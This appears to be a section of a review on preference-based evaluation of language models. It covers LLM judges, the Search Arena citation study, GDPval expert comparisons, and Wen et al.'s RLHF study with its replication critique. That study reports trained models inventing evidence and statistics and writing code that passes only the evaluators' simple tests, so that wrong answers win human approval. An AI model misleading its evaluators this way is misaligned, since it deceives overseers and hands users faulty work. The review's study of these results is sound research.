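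*No Free Labels* (2025) examines this problem using answers that people had marked as correct or incorrect. One question, for example, calls for a comparison of three ways to report a company's stake in another company. Judges graded least reliably on the questions they could not answer themselves, and giving them a correct answer written by a person helped. A judge can then compare the answer it is grading with the correct one instead of relying on its own understanding of the subject.

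A reference answer helps less with points it doesn't cover. In *FinLFQA* (2025), GPT-4o graded answers about companies' financial reports using both the reports and the reference answers. On 50 examples, its accuracy scores correlated at 0.81 with those of annotators who had a background in finance. The correlation was only 0.63 for scores on whether the reports supported every claim. Part of that gap could be chance with so few examples, but it makes sense that a reference answer helps more with checking a profit figure than with checking whether each supporting sentence is sound.

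An official marking scheme can serve the same purpose as a reference answer. *Magis-Bench* (2026) uses 74 questions from Brazilian examinations for court judges, each with the examiners' own rubric. Four leading models marked the answers of 23 models and ranked them almost identically, with an agreement of 0.984, where 1 is perfect. The four models also gave nearly full marks to answers written with access to the rubric, as expected. These results show that they can apply a rubric consistently, but not that they would give the same marks as a human examiner.

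*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) compared an LLM's marks with those of human experts and found substantial differences. Models took the qualifying exam for the Polish board that hears appeals over public contracts, and both an LLM and experienced board members marked the written work. The three models scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice part, where the examiners expected more than 90%. So evaluators can't assume that an LLM judge knows this area of law well enough to mark the exam.

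### When people approve wrong answers

People have the same difficulty when they lack the time or knowledge to check an answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes this worse, using two small models that are now old.

The researchers used two tasks in which they knew which answers were right. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had three minutes, too little time for most people to read the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens. In the second, another model wrote programs. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on test cases they made up.

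They trained the question-answering model twice, once with a reward model based on people's ratings of such arguments and once with one based on Arena votes. For programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly tried simple ones. The table shows how people's verdicts changed after training.

| Training | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
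|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers hardly changed, but people approved more answers because they caught fewer mistakes. In one case, their verdicts were less accurate than chance. They used the full three minutes on the questions before and after the models' training, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards, so they had not become lazier. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

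A later replication casts doubt on the cause. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reran the version based on Arena votes and found two serious problems. The training code cut each passage to about 480 tokens, which left 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable by GPT-4o's assessment, and the reward model was given none of the passage. The model being trained therefore usually could not find the right answer, and the reward model could not have identified it, so persuasive writing was the main way to earn a higher reward.

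Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, while in the original study it stayed close to 50%. When they cut the passage short again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The newer model or the reasoning step therefore explains part of the difference. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the other two versions, but they found that the code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

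Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They point out that many companies cut long texts to save computing power. They withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because real annotators rarely have time to check a long source.

The human results still show that people can approve more answers from a model that has not improved. But they are weak evidence that ordinary preference training has this effect, because here neither the model nor the reward model had the information needed to be right. The corrected run suggests the opposite, since training with a reward model that had also learned from general preference votes made the answers much more accurate.

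### Citations that voters may not open

A citation should make an answer easier to check, but it can also impress a voter who never opens it. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a separate tab on the Arena site to collect 12,652 votes on models that search the web. They added features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry model, as Arena's style control does.

An LLM compared each claim in about 800 conversations with the page cited for it. In predicting which answer won, citations that supported the claim had a weight of 0.29, and irrelevant ones had 0.27. One more unit of either kind, on the study's scale, would raise an answer's chance of winning against an otherwise equal one from 50% to about 57%. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

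Voters would have needed a lot of patience to tell these citations apart. Answers to requests for recommendations cited 6.9 sources on average, so checking both answers could mean opening about 14 pages. Some irrelevant citations were also close to the topic, and the claims they were attached to differed only slightly from the sources.

The study did not change any citations, so it can't prove that they influenced the votes. Voters may have preferred answers with many sources because those answers were more thorough. A controlled experiment would add irrelevant citations to one of two identical answers. Still, the nearly equal weights for supporting and irrelevant citations are hard to explain if voters were checking the sources.

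Miroyan and colleagues also got a more encouraging result when they ran Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search in Arena's ordinary chat, with citations turned off. The version without search won 156 votes and the version with search won 143, with 245 ties. But on requests to look up a fact, voters significantly preferred the version with search. Since they saw no citations, they may have noticed the better information, although precise dates and figures can sound convincing even when they are wrong.

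### Judges' rankings against tests of knowledge and safety

Researchers can also compare whole rankings of models with those from tests that have an answer key. Feuer et al. did this for eight leading models in their study of LLM judges. LiveBench and HELM, two collections of such tests, correlated at 0.94 with each other. Arena-Hard, in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with a baseline's, correlated at 0.81 with Arena's public votes, but only at 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM.

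According to the paper's summary, LLM judges' preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures of knowledge, safety and instruction following. Its figures are less clear, because with only eight models, a correlation of 0.40 could reflect anything from a moderate negative relationship to a strong positive one. Public votes correlated at 0.65 and 0.68 with the two collections of tests, so they were probably related to ability as well as style.

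The researchers took a model's answers to the Arena-Hard questions and changed one important fact in each, for example turning a claim that something always holds into a claim that it never does. This lowered the judge's score for the model by 13%. Shortening the answers as much as possible lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%. Sarcasm is a larger change, since it affects every sentence and a false fact may affect only one. But a single false fact can make an answer useless, while most users could still use a correct answer in an irritating tone.

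They also tested models before and after training on preferences. These are the results for a model first trained on a dataset called Magpie.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge's score (Arena-Hard) | 18.0 | 40.8 |
| World knowledge | 23.6 | 21.8 |
| Instruction following | 36.6 | 38.5 |
| Safety | 43.9 | 48.9 |

The judge's score more than doubled, while knowledge fell slightly. Two other models showed the same pattern, though the judge's scores rose less and safety improved by less than one point. The higher scores may be partly deserved, but they are not evidence that the model knows more.

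### The right answer and the explanation

Reasoning models often produce an explanation or proof along with a final answer. A program can usually check the answer, but evaluators still rely on the opinions of people or LLM judges to assess an ordinary written explanation.

Tan and colleagues propose that judges consider first whether an answer does what the user asked, then whether it is correct, and only then whether people like its style. In their example, a user asks for the capital of Spain. "Barcelona" is wrong, but it should beat "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't attempt an answer. A correct answer should beat both. Under this rule, preference would decide only between two explanations that both reach the right answer.

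Checking the final answer doesn't show whether the explanation is sound. Wen and colleagues' reading questions each had two choices, so a model that saw too little of the passage to know the answer would still guess right about half the time. Grading by an answer key would give those guesses full credit, even when the model invented evidence to support them.

The evaluators' comments in the same study suggest what people reward when they read an argument. Before training, the model often argued for one choice and ended by defending the other, so its mistakes were easy to spot. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence looked more relevant. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. The trained programming model also wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own few tests. In one example, a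 program written after training passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. A program written before training passed 58.3% of the full set, but its mistake was easy to find.

Training can remove the visible signs of a mistake without removing the mistake. This is a problem because people trust consistent arguments more than contradictory ones, normally with good reason.

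LLM judges' accuracy on mathematical proofs can also be misleading. According to Tan and colleagues, reward models reached up to 97% accuracy on an older benchmark that pairs correct and incorrect proofs, but the best ones they tested scored only 64% on *JudgeBench*. They suspect that the models had seen the older benchmark's data in training. Evaluators can avoid this problem when proofs are written in a formal language such as Lean, because a computer can check every step. Judges then only need to decide which valid proof is easier to understand.

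### Experts compare finished work

Preference evaluation is strongest when people compare work from their own occupation. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test from OpenAI. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a slide deck, spreadsheet or engineering design. A task would take an expert seven hours on average.

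OpenAI used 220 of the tasks for its main comparisons. Other experts in the occupation read the request and the files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work and explained their choices. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, whereas a visitor to Arena can vote within seconds. Each model did every task three times, and three experts judged each attempt, so each model had nine comparisons per task.

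The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. OpenAI also trained an automatic grader, which agreed with them 66% of the time. That small gap doesn't rule out one-sided errors, including a preference for OpenAI's own models. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts, and the grader can't grade all 220 tasks.

The experts may sometimes have guessed the source of the work they were judging, because the researchers removed model names from the file names but left the work itself unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

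The original study found that Claude Opus 4.1 did best. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans* reports results for GPT-4o, Arora's *GDPVAL* (2025) for GPT-5.2 Thinking, and the news site AIGazine for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 Pro.

| Model | Wins or ties against professionals |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.7% |
| GPT-5 | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% |

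These percentages count ties as wins, so a model exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50%. If they tied on 20% of tasks and split the rest evenly, for example, the model would score 60%. Claude Opus 4.1 was behind, because the professionals won 52.4% of comparisons outright. GPT-5.2 Thinking lost only 29.1%, which puts it ahead unless more than about 42% of its comparisons were ties. With 220 tasks, the margin of error could be as much as 6 points, so the difference between the two GPT-5.2 models may be due to chance.

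Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* tests later models on the same tasks, with web browsing and the ability to execute commands, and calculates Elo ratings from blind comparisons. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led the leaderboard with 1,890 points, followed by GPT-5.5. Stronger models have come out since. The ratings rank the models but don't measure how often experts would prefer a model's work to a professional's.

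The experts' explanations show that Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they had not fully followed the instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. OpenAI then wrote a prompt telling GPT-5 to check its work and look at the finished pages. This removed the black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs and raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. The experts were right to care about the squares, since a client would also object to them, but the higher win rate doesn't necessarily mean that the analysis in the reports improved.

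### From a preferred document to a good result

An expert's preference for a report is still a prediction about how useful it will be. *GDPval* doesn't check whether a sales plan raises sales or a part fits the machine. Its requests state the full context, while professionals often have to find out what a client needs. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when given less context. The tasks also leave out work that depends on conversation, confidential information or special software.

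A win rate also gives every loss the same weight. Suppose a model saves a company $300 on each of 100 reports, but one report contains a mistake that costs $50,000. The model could win most of the comparisons and still leave the company $20,000 worse off.

In programming, people's approval can be compared directly with whether a program works, because tests can check it. In the study by Wen and colleagues, people's verdicts correlated at 0.49 with whether a program passed the full set of tests. The correlation with passing just the two simplest tests was higher, at 0.59, and close to the 0.63 correlation between two people's verdicts. The verdicts therefore reflected whether a program worked on easy cases more than whether it was fully correct.

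Such mistakes can distort estimates of how much time AI saves. Patwardhan and colleagues consider an expert who tries the model first and does the task personally if the result isn't good enough. With one attempt per task, and ignoring the time the model needs, the average time is

hours per task = review time + share rejected × time to do the task

Suppose an expert takes seven hours to do a task and one hour to review a model's attempt, and 70 of 100 attempts are good enough. If the expert correctly rejects the other 30 and redoes them, the average time per task falls from seven hours to 3.1. If the expert mistakenly approves nine of those 30, the average falls to about 2.5 hours, but the extra time saved comes from sending faulty work to nine clients. That error rate is about the same as the rate at which people in Wen and colleagues' study approved wrong programs before the model's additional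 training.
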